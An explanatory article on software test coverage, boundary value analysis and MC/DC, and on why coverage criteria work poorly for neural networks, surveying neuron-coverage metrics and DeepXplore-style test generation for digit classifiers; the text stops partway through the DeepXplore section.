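# Test Coverage, Decision Boundaries and Edge Cases in Neural Networks

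## What does test coverage measure, and what is an edge case?

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of some other set of items in it, that a collection of tests (a test suite) exercises at least once. Programmers use it to judge whether they have tested enough and to find untested code. An edge case is an input at or near a point where the correct behaviour, or the program's behaviour, changes, such as the 29th of February for a calendar program. Mistakes are common at such points, so testers add extra tests there.

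Test coverage and edge-case testing were developed for programs that people write line by line. A neural network is also a program, but its designers write a modest amount of arithmetic, and an automatic procedure then uses examples to set thousands or billions of numbers inside it. Whether coverage and edge-case testing still work on neural networks depends on what they measure in ordinary code.

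### Statement, branch and path coverage

Suppose a function sets the price of a museum ticket. An adult pays 10, a visitor under 18 pays 5, and a member gets 2 off either price.

```
def ticket(age, member):
    price = 10
    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    if member:
        price = price - 2
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run at least once. A single test with a member aged 10 reaches 100%, because both conditions hold and the computer runs all six statements below the heading line. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that occur during the tests. Full branch coverage requires each `if` to be true in one test and false in another, which takes a second visitor, such as a non-member aged 40, for whom the computer skips both indented lines. Path coverage is the share of code paths that the tests follow. A code path is one complete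 sequence of branch outcomes from start to end, so two `if` lines with two outcomes each give four paths.

| Criterion | Tests that reach 100% | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | member aged 10 | 1 |
| Branch coverage | member aged 10; non-member aged 40 | 2 |
| Path coverage | member aged 10; non-member aged 10; member aged 40; non-member aged 40 | 4 |

The extra tests can catch a bug that a suite with full branch coverage misses. If the programmer had typed `price = 3` instead of `price = price - 2`, the member aged 10 would still correctly pay 3 and the non-member aged 40 would still pay 10, so a branch suite with just these two visitors would pass. An adult member would pay 3 instead of 8, but only the path suite includes that visitor.

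Statement coverage is even weaker. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives a two-line program in which one test runs every statement but yields the same result if the programmer mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and".

Path coverage is often impractical, though, because each further independent `if` doubles the number of paths. Ten in a row give 1,024 paths, thirty give more than a billion, and a loop with no limit on its repetitions gives infinitely many. Most projects therefore measure only statement and branch coverage.

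### MC/DC and aviation software

A single `if` can join several conditions. Suppose the museum extends the lower price to students of any age, so the line becomes `if age < 18 or student`. Testing it with two non-students, aged 10 and 40, makes the decision true once and false once, which is full branch coverage. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had left out `or student`.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap by requiring tests which show that each condition changes the outcome of the decision on its own. For a decision of the form "A or B", three tests are enough: A alone true, B alone true, and neither true. Comparing "A alone" with "neither" isolates the effect of A, and comparing "B alone" with "neither" isolates the effect of B. A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2^*n*.

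The difference is large in real aircraft code. Hayhurst and colleagues at NASA, Boeing, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne units. About four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would require about 69 billion tests and take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests.

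MC/DC is prominent because of aviation rules. Developers of airborne software long followed a document called DO-178B to get approval. Under it, a safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on how severe the consequences of its failure would be. Developers must reach full statement coverage at levels A, B and C, full decision coverage (another name for branch coverage) at A and B, and MC/DC at level A, the most critical. DO-178C succeeded DO-178B in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. According to LDRA, a company that sells coverage tools, DO-178C still requires MC/DC at level A.

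Under these rules, engineers use coverage to measure tests, not to write them. They derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code did not run. Code that did not run may mean that a test is missing, or that the program contains a function the requirements don't call for. Engineers measure coverage to find such functions, since tests derived from the requirements may never run them.

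### The assumption behind coverage

Nobody can run a sizeable program on every possible input, and Hayhurst and colleagues give this as a reason why testers came to rely on coverage of the code's structure. Relying on it makes sense only if inputs that take the same path tend to succeed or fail together, so that one of them can stand for the rest. This is a good assumption for the ticket function. The computer performs the same steps for non-members aged 40 and 41, and it never uses the age again after comparing it with 18, so a mistake in one of those steps would affect both visitors.

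This is only a tendency. If the programmer had typed `age <= 18` instead of `age < 18`, all four tests in the table would still pass with 100% path coverage, but an 18-year-old would pay 5 instead of 10. That visitor would take the same path as a 10-year-old, for whom the price is right.

Coverage also cannot detect missing code. If the museum meant to admit children under 5 free and the programmer forgot to write that rule, the tests could still run every line of the program. Full coverage of any of these kinds therefore does not prove that a program is correct.

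Experiments have given conflicting results on how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) randomly drew 31,000 test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They used a tool to make thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small edit such as a reversed condition, and counted how many of them each suite detected as faulty.

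When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled suites of all sizes, coverage and fault detection rose together. For Joda Time, a date library, the rank correlation (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated) was between 0.80 and 0.85. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, it fell to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Much of the apparent link arose because bigger suites cover more code and also find more faults. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection little better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage is not evidence of a good suite. However, their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found the link only at those levels.

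Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in rejecting the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers do not pick tests at random until they have a hundred. They also argue that coverage and suite size rise together so closely that fixing the size removes much of the variation in coverage, which inevitably weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. They cite a contrary result from 2014, when Gopinath and two co-workers compared 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with fault detection.

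Their own experiment used 231 real faults from the histories of Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order, kept a test only if it covered something new, and compared these tests with an equal number picked at random. On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to expose the fault. But when they reduced a suite that detected a fault to only the tests needed for full coverage, it often no longer detected the fault.

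The later experiment uses real faults and comes closer to the choice a developer faces. It supports using coverage to decide which test to add next, but not treating testing as complete at 100% coverage.

### Boundary value analysis

The mistaken `<=` in the ticket function is an error that coverage alone can miss. The intended boundary is the place where the correct answer changes, which under the museum's rule is between ages 17 and 18. The faulty program's answer changes between 18 and 19 instead. The program is therefore wrong only for age 18, and a tester who tries 10 and 40 will not find the error.

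Boundary value analysis means testing at, just inside and just outside the limits given in a specification. For the ticket function, that means testing ages 17, 18 and 19, and the test at 18 exposes the fault.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, illustrate the practice with a Java method that adds two integers. An ordinary Java integer runs from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, that is, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 (the paper misprints these limits). For each of the two numbers a tester picks five values:

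- the minimum, −2^31
- the minimum plus one
- an ordinary value such as 100
- the maximum minus one
- the maximum, 2^31 − 1

Pairing five values of one number with five of the other gives 25 tests, out of about 18 billion billion possible pairs.

The method has no branches, so it has only one path. Testing it with 2 + 3 gives 100% statement, branch and path coverage, and the answer is right. The 25 boundary tests all follow the same path, but in 12 of them the true sum is too large or too small for a Java integer. Java then wraps round to the other end of the range without warning, so the largest integer plus 100 gives a large negative number.

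Twenty-five tests can be so effective because the tester knows where the limits are. The specification or the programming language defines them, each limit is a point on a number line, and the tester has only two numbers to vary.

### Neural networks and the digits of MNIST

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. In most of the network a simple function called ReLU follows, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and bias *b*, the neuron's output is

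max(0, *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ).

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) work through a toy network with two inputs and no biases. One neuron has weights 4 and 1, so for the inputs 0 and 1 it computes 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and outputs 1. The neuron next to it has weights 0 and −2, so for the same inputs it computes −2 and outputs 0.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer does not apply ReLU and produces one score for each possible answer, or class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. A network that assigns inputs to classes is called a classifier.

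MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 reserved for testing. A network that reads these digits takes in 784 numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. With a single layer of 100 neurons between input and output, it has 79,510 weights and biases.

Those values start out random and are set by training, not by a programmer. A program feeds the network an image with a known label, compares the ten scores with that label, and shifts each weight and bias slightly in the direction that favours the right digit. It repeats this over the 60,000 images not reserved for testing, usually several times. The trained network contains no line of code that states what makes an image a 7.

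A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its top two classes tie, so that a small change to the input can flip the answer. Weißl and colleagues give the example of an image of a 5 for which a network rates both 5 and 6 as likely. Such an image lies near the boundary between the two digits, and darkening a few pixels may move it across. The ticket function's boundary is visible in the line that compares the age with 18, but the digit reader's boundary depends on all 79,510 trained numbers together, and finding it takes a search.

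A tester who finds an input near the boundary also has to know the right answer. The test oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input. It is the museum's price list for the ticket function, arithmetic for the adding method, and the label supplied with each image for MNIST. An altered image has no such label. If the tester gradually bends a 5 towards a 6, somebody has to label each version by eye, and people may well disagree about the versions near the middle.

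## Why do code paths say so little about a neural network?

The code for a trained digit reader can be very short. This version has one layer of 256 ReLU neurons between the pixels and the ten scores.

```
def read_digit(pixels):
    hidden = relu(W1 @ pixels + b1)
    scores = W2 @ hidden + b2
    return argmax(scores)
```

`W1` and `W2` are tables of weights, `b1` and `b2` are lists of biases, and `@` computes the weighted sums for a whole layer at once. `argmax` picks the digit with the highest score. These lines contain no `if`, so the computer performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every image. Running the code on any single 28-by-28-pixel image therefore gives 100% statement, branch and path coverage, whether the image shows a 7, a shoe or nothing at all.

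Coverage would also be 100% for an untrained network. With random weights and biases, the function would name the right digit about one time in ten, and one image would still run every line. A good digit reader differs from a useless one only in these 203,530 numbers, which the program loads as data. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) conclude in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that the code holds no information about how the network decides.

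In the early study *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, and measured how many lines of the Python code this executed. They also measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold, here 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one test input.

| Task | Line coverage | Neuron coverage |
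|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10.0–28.6% |

For most of the networks, a single random input achieved 100% line coverage. Pei and colleagues took the gap between the two columns as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure. The figures show that line coverage cannot distinguish a thorough test suite from a single image, but they do not show that neuron coverage can, because a measure can be hard to satisfy and still have little to do with faults.

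Pei and colleagues counted only the Python code, which calls a large library to do the arithmetic. That library contains many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of these depend on the sizes of the tables, which the designer chose, and hardly any depend on the values in the input. Different images therefore mostly take the same branches in the library too.

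Line coverage keeps its ordinary use for the code around the network, such as the part that loads an image and scales its pixels.

### Treating each ReLU as an if-statement

A ReLU does make a choice, even though the short program hides it. A programmer can write it out:

```
if v > 0:
    output = v
else:
    output = 0
```

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a neural network that recognizes digits into a program with one `if` for each neuron. The program gives the same answers as the network. An image's path through these branches is its activation pattern, the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off.

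The number of tests needed for coverage thus depends on how the programmer writes the arithmetic. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) note in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that some networks use the smooth arctangent function in place of ReLU. The arctangent contains no `if`, so one test satisfies MC/DC, the strictest aviation criterion. They call MC/DC intractable for ReLU networks because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

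This second claim is wrong because it describes path coverage, not MC/DC. The `if` in a ReLU has a single condition, so MC/DC only requires each neuron to be on in one test and off in another. For 256 neurons there are 512 outcomes to cover, and each image produces 256 of them. This requirement is close to neuron coverage.

MC/DC has a different problem. The outcome of an ordinary decision such as "A or B" depends only on which conditions are true, but whether a neuron is on also depends on the size of the values it receives from earlier neurons. Sun and colleagues show this with their two-input toy network. For the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), the three neurons in the first layer are on, off and on both times. Yet a neuron in the next layer computes −2 for one input and 0.7 for the other, so it switches from off to on.

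For path coverage, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats activation patterns as the counterpart of execution paths and calls covering all of them intractable. Each of the 256 ReLUs can be on or off, which allows up to 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77. Testing each pattern once, at a billion tests a second, would take more than 10^60 years.

### How many patterns can occur?

Many combinations of branches in an ordinary program are impossible. For example, no visitor to the museum is both under 5 and over 65. The same may be true of a network, in which case 2^256 would overstate how many combinations there are to test. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the best-developed argument of this type.

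Take a network with *N* neurons and *n* inputs. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in any sufficiently large cube of inputs, the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume is at most

(*T* × *N*)^*n* / *n*!  if *N* is at least *n*, and 2^*N* if *N* is at most *n*.

Here *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and *T* is a constant that depends on the limits in the conditions below. The average is over networks with random weights and biases. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, although the theoretical maximum grows exponentially with it. The proof requires four conditions and also excludes networks that reuse the same weight in several places, as many image classifiers do.

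- The weights come from a continuous distribution.
- The biases do too, even when one knows all the weights and the other biases.
- On average, no neuron's value changes too steeply as the input changes.
- The biases do not cluster too tightly around particular values.

The bound is easiest to understand for a network with a single input. As that input increases, a new pattern begins only when some neuron switches on or off. For there to be many patterns, a typical neuron's value would have to cross its switching point many times, which rarely happens with random weights.

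Wide networks with standard random initialisation meet the conditions on steepness and clustering, but they are not guaranteed to do so after training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted patterns while training a network with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST. They counted along straight lines through the blank image and one of the digits. The theory predicts about 96 patterns along such a line, one for each neuron, and the count stayed near 96 throughout training. It rose only slightly when they replaced some labels with random ones, which forces the network to memorise.

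Path coverage is still impractical despite this result. The digit reader with 256 ReLUs has fewer neurons than inputs, so the bound is 2^256 and excludes no patterns. For a network with 10,000 neurons, the theoretical maximum is about 10^3010 patterns. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for the whole input space, *N*^*n* / *n*!, is about 10^1205, which is still far more than anybody could test. The count is small along a line because a line has one dimension, whereas the space of images has 784.

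Most of those 784-number inputs look like static, though, and a tester cares only about images that people can read as digits. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such images share a manageable number of patterns. If *n* images produce *m* different patterns, their "redundancy ratio" is (*n* − *m*)/*n*. The ratio is 0 when every image has its own pattern and close to 1 when nearly all the images share a few patterns.

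He and colleagues trained 115 networks to read digits, each with a single layer of ReLUs whose width differed between networks. The narrowest layer produced far fewer activation patterns than there were images. In the widest layers, there were almost as many patterns as images, for both the training and test sets. When given random inputs, networks with 40 to 60 neurons produced fewer than one pattern for every five inputs. The patterns are thus packed most densely in the region where the digits lie, and He and colleagues present evidence that training increases this density.

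Testers count paths because one input can stand for the others on its path. This is little help in a wide enough digit reader, where almost every digit takes a path that no other digit in the dataset takes. A thousand test images then cover about a thousand of 10^77 paths, so measuring coverage amounts to counting the tests. Odena and Goodfellow rejected a similar measure for their testing tool, arguing that if every new list of neuron outputs counted as new coverage, most inputs would qualify and the measure would give no guidance.

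Images with similar patterns tend to show the same digit. He et al. also classified images by their patterns alone, giving each image the label of the training images with the most similar patterns. With wide layers, this was right more than 90% of the time. A tester could therefore try to group similar patterns, but would have to decide how similar two patterns must be, which is never necessary with the paths of an ordinary program.

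### A fault inside a covered path

Even if a tester could cover every pattern, one test per pattern would leave nearly all possible images untried. Each of the 784 pixels has 256 brightness levels, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Spread over 10^77 patterns, that is an average of at least 10^1811 images per pattern. Leaving the other images untested is harmless only if the network's outputs for images with the same pattern are either all correct or all wrong.

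A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show that they need not. For *x* between 0 and 1, let

h₁ = ReLU(*x* − 0.3), h₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.7), *y* = h₁ − 3h₂.

The network answers A when *y* is positive and B otherwise. It should answer A for every *x* above 0.3 and B for the rest. Two ReLUs allow four on/off patterns, but h₂ can be on only when h₁ is on too, so three are reachable. Tests at *x* = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 cover all three patterns, and all the tests pass.

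| *x* | h₁ | h₂ | *y* | Answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B | B |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.1 | B | A |

The last row is an input that the tests did not include. When both neurons are on, *y* equals 1.8 − 2*x*, which falls to zero at *x* = 0.9. Every *x* above 0.9 therefore gets B, even though it has the same pattern as 0.8. The decision boundary at 0.9 lies inside a path because no neuron switches there.

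If the final choice between A and B also counts as a branch, there is a fourth reachable path, with both neurons on and the answer B. Covering it takes a test above 0.9, which would expose this fault but not every fault of this type. Suppose B were the right answer from 0.95 upwards. A test at 0.97 would then complete the coverage and pass, even though the network would still give the wrong answer for inputs between 0.9 and 0.95. Full path coverage missed the mistaken `<=` in the ticket function in the same way.

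Gopinath and colleagues found such a boundary in their digit reader. They took an image of a 3 and varied one pixel at a time, keeping the other 783 fixed. For each pixel, a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying given conditions, searched for a brightness that would change the answer without switching any ReLU on or off. This worked for one pixel, and turning it black changed the answer from 3 to 8. When they varied two pixels at once, it worked for 93 of the 741 pairs they tried. The network was weak, with 92% accuracy, so these counts may not be typical. But the cause is general. While the ReLU pattern stays the same, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and two such sums can be equal in the middle of a region.

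The altered 3 is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong but a person would still give the same answer. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites such inputs as a reason the assumption behind coverage fails for neural networks.

### Comparison with ordinary numerical code

Any program that does arithmetic, not just a neural network, can have faults that depend on values rather than paths. The Java adding method gives right and wrong answers on the same path. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately put a badly written formula into the training code of a digit reader. The network reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered the fault. Their tool, which randomly alters images and keeps those that produce unfamiliar neuron outputs, soon found images for which the result was "not a number" (NaN).

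But testers of ordinary numerical code have other help. Suppose a programmer converts Celsius to Fahrenheit with `f = c * 1.8 + 23`, where the last number should be 32. Every result is 9 degrees too low, so any test that checks the result will fail. A colleague who knows the formula can also find the mistake by reading the line. The line has only two constants, so correct results at two temperatures would confirm both. The digit reader has 203,530 constants, and nobody has a formula to compare them with.

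A particular branch in a neural network also does not correspond to any requirement. Avionics engineers can investigate code that no test has run by tracing it to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a ReLU that no test has activated. Cheng and colleagues observe that most of a network's specification is implicit in its training data. They propose linking each neuron to a recognisable feature of the input, but managed this only partially for a network that predicts motion on a highway. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), this is difficult because designers cannot impose a meaning on a neuron and can only try to work one out after training.

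The parts of a network are also less separate than those of ordinary code. In the ticket function, the line `price = 5` affects only visitors under 18. In the digit reader, a weight that connects a central pixel to a neuron affects all ten scores whenever that pixel is not black and the neuron is on.

### Fixing a line and retraining a network

The programmer repairs the ticket function by changing `<=` to `<`. This changes the price only for visitors aged 18, as anyone who reads the line can confirm.

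Developers usually repair a failure by training the network further, with the failed input among the examples. This can go wrong in the two-neuron network, which contains six numbers: two weights of 1 on the input, the biases −0.3 and −0.7, and the output weights 1 and −3. One small training step on the failed input 0.95 moves all six in the direction that raises *y*. With a step size of 0.01, the first bias becomes −0.29, the second becomes −0.73, and the four weights move by less than 0.03 each.

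The repair removes one fault and creates another, although all four tests pass. The input 0.95 now gets A, as does every other *x* above 0.9, and the tests at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 still pass. But the first neuron now switches on at about 0.287 instead of 0.3, so inputs between those values, which the network used to classify correctly as B, now get A.

A person could repair this network cleanly by changing the −3 to −2, because with two neurons the effect of each number is easy to see. Nobody can do the same by eye with 203,530 numbers. Developers can often reduce the risk by training on old and new examples together. Pei and colleagues raised the accuracy of some networks by up to 3% when they added the failures they found to the training data. However, as DeepMind (2019) notes, testing on a separate set of data reveals average performance, which can improve while some inputs that used to succeed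 begin to fail.

The essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* argues that a programmer who has fixed a bug in ordinary software can expect it to stay fixed, while a developer who has retrained a language model such as ChatGPT knows only that the bad behaviour is absent for the prompts that somebody tested. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since edits to ordinary code also break things elsewhere, which is why programmers rerun old tests. But they can usually read the code to learn which inputs an edit could affect. Retraining may change every weight, and any input close to a decision boundary may end up on the other side of it.

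## Can coverage of neurons replace coverage of code?

Since 2017, researchers have proposed measures that count events among a network's neurons instead of lines or branches. In ordinary code, the items to cover are the lines and branches the programmer wrote, but in a network the measure's designer has to choose them. The score depends heavily on that choice.

### Outputs of single neurons

Pei and colleagues began with neuron coverage, which treats a neuron much like a statement in code. A neuron is covered once its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. At 100% coverage, every neuron's output has exceeded *t*, though not necessarily for the same input.

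Proponents of neuron coverage argue that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so activating more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of two different digits shared 46. Neuron coverage therefore responds to the variety of digits in a test suite.

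But neuron coverage does not measure whether features have been tested in combination. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown for a car because a neuron for noses and a neuron for red things are both active. A test suite with an ordinary face and a red car would activate both neurons, so it could reach full coverage without including a red nose.

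Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They run the training images through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. *K*-multisection coverage divides this range into *k* equal bins and counts the bins that the tests hit:

bins hit / (*k* × number of neurons).

At 100%, the tests have produced outputs in every part of every neuron's training range.

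Two related measures count outputs outside the range. Neuron boundary coverage is

(neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons).

Strong neuron activation coverage is the fraction of neurons that the tests push above their training range. A score of 100% would mean that the tests had pushed every neuron above its range or, for boundary coverage, both above and below it.

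A layer of three ReLU neurons and four test inputs is enough to compute all of these by hand.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Test 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Test 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Test 4 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0, test 2 alone covers all three neurons. With a threshold of 0.5, the tests no longer cover neuron B because its highest output is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.75, they cover only A.

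For *k* = 2, each neuron has a lower and an upper bin. The tests hit both bins of A but only the lower bins of B and C, so they cover four of the six bins. For *k* = 10, each bin is 0.1 wide and the tests hit three bins per neuron. A's output of 1.30 and C's output of 0.10 lie outside the training ranges, so they fill no bin and count towards boundary coverage instead.

| Measure | Setting | Items covered | Score |
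|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | *t* = 0 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage | *t* = 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Neuron coverage | *t* = 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| *K*-multisection coverage | *k* = 2 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| *K*-multisection coverage | *k* = 10 | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| *K*-multisection coverage | *k* = 1,000 | 10 of 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Boundary coverage | none | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Strong activation coverage | none | 1 of 3 | 33% |

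The same four tests score anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. Boundary coverage also cannot reach 100% in this layer. A ReLU never outputs less than zero, so no input can push A or B below its range, and the highest possible score is four of six.

An ordinary image can produce a neuron output beyond the training range, though Ma and colleagues call such outputs corner cases. If MNIST's training and test images are alike, a neuron's highest output over all 70,000 images has a one-in-seven chance of coming from one of the 10,000 test images, so strong activation coverage should be about 14% by chance. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5, but 38.5% for the smaller LeNet-1. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured only about 1% for networks of the same three designs. The two teams used different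 code and probably differently trained networks, and either difference could explain the gap.

### Pairs of neurons and decision paths

Counting neurons one at a time ignores how they affect each other. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion, to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The earlier neuron plays the part of a condition and the later one the part of the decision. Under their sign-sign coverage, two test inputs cover a pair if three things hold:

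- the earlier neuron switches on or off between the two inputs
- every other neuron in its layer stays on or stays off
- the later neuron switches too

At 100%, the tests have shown this for every pair. Two adjacent layers of 256 neurons form 65,536 pairs.

In the two-input toy network that Sun and colleagues use, the three neurons of the first layer compute 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the input (0.1, 0), and −1, 2 and −1 for the input (0, −1). The first neuron switches off, the second stays on because Sun and colleagues count zero as on, and the third stays off. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14 and also switches off, so the two inputs cover the pair made up of that neuron and the first neuron of the first layer.

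The example also shows a weakness of sign-sign coverage, which fixes whether the other neurons are on but not how large their outputs are. The later neuron computes 2*h*₁ − 7*h*₂ + *h*₃, where the *h*s are the outputs of the first layer. Nearly all of the fall in this value comes from *h*₂, which rose from 0 to 2. If the first neuron had switched off and the other outputs had stayed the same, the result would have been 0, which still counts as on.

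Value-sign coverage applies when no earlier neuron switches. It requires an earlier neuron's value to change by an amount the tester considers significant, and the later neuron to switch. Two further variants accept a large change in the later neuron instead of a switch. On the MNIST test images, Usman and colleagues measured coverage of 8% to 15% for LeNet-5 across the four variants, but 6% to 100% for LeNet-1. They treated groups of neurons as units to keep the calculation manageable.

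In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) look for a closer counterpart to a program's path in the neurons that matter most for a particular answer. They distribute the winning score backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share, so that the shares in every layer add up to the score. In each layer, they select neurons in order of share, largest first, until the selected shares add up to more than a chosen fraction of the score, such as 80%. The selected neurons form the image's critical decision path.

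These neurons do affect the network's answers. In a digit-reading network, the paths at 80% contained about 13% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the network's answer for 95.8% of the training images, while zeroing all the others changed it for only 1.9%.

To turn paths into a coverage measure, Xie and colleagues sort the training images of each class into groups with similar paths and merge each group's paths into one typical path. They then compare a test image's path with every typical path of the class that the network chose. The overlap in a layer is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They split that interval into *m* bins, and the score is

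bins hit / (classes × groups per class × layers × *m*).

A second version uses the distance between neuron outputs in place of the overlap.

Full coverage here requires tests that show every degree of overlap, from almost none to complete, with every typical path in every layer, so following each path once is not enough. Xie and colleagues divided the degree of overlap into 200 bins for each path and layer. With ten digits, four groups per digit and five layers, that makes 40,000 bins. An image can fill at most 20 of them, one for each of its digit's four groups in each of the five layers, so full coverage would take at least 2,000 images.

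### Distance from the training data

Boundary coverage treats a neuron's output just outside the training range the same as one far outside it. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) instead measures how much the list of neuron outputs for a new image differs from the lists for the training images.

One version estimates how densely the training lists are packed around the new list and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so the surprise is high where there are few training examples. Another version divides one distance by another. Suppose a network classifies a new image as a 5. Let *a* be the distance from the new image's list to the nearest list of a training image that the network also classifies as a 5. Let *b* be the distance from that training image's list to the nearest list of a training image that the network classifies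 as another digit. The surprise is *a*/*b*. If *b* is 4, the surprise is 0.5 when *a* is 2 and 1.5 when *a* is 6.

To measure surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit *U* into bins and calculates the share of bins that the tests hit. At 100%, the suite contains images at every level of surprise up to *U*. The tester has to choose *U* because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim and colleagues note that very surprising inputs may also be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. Each image has only one surprise value and fills at most one bin, so covering 1,000 bins takes at least 1,000 images.

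In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object to thresholds and bins altogether. Unlike a statement that does not run, a neuron whose output is below the threshold can still affect the network's answer. The outputs of neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, and counting neurons separately misses this.

Their measure, NLC, uses covariance, which shows how strongly two quantities vary together. For each test input, one takes how far each of two neurons is from its own average and multiplies the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its outputs spread. For a layer of *m* neurons, NLC is

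(1/*m*²) × the sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all neurons *i* and *j*,

and the score for a network is the sum over its layers. The three-neuron layer above scores about 0.06 on its four tests.

A test suite's NLC score is useful only for comparison with another suite on the same network, because NLC has no upper limit and so no score represents 100% coverage. The score can also fall when a tester adds an input whose neuron outputs are close to average. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it would rise, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute that fix in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

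### How DeepXplore generates tests

Testers can also use coverage to create tests. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, alters images to activate new neurons and find errors without anyone labelling the results. It requires at least two networks trained for the same task.

The tool starts from a seed image that all the networks classify in the same way, say as a 5. It picks one network at random, along with a neuron that no test has yet activated. It then alters the image to increase

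(sum of the other networks' probabilities for 5) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for 5) + λ₂ × (the inactive neuron's output).

The first two terms favour images for which the chosen network no longer outputs 5 but the others still do. The third favours images that activate the new neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the three terms.

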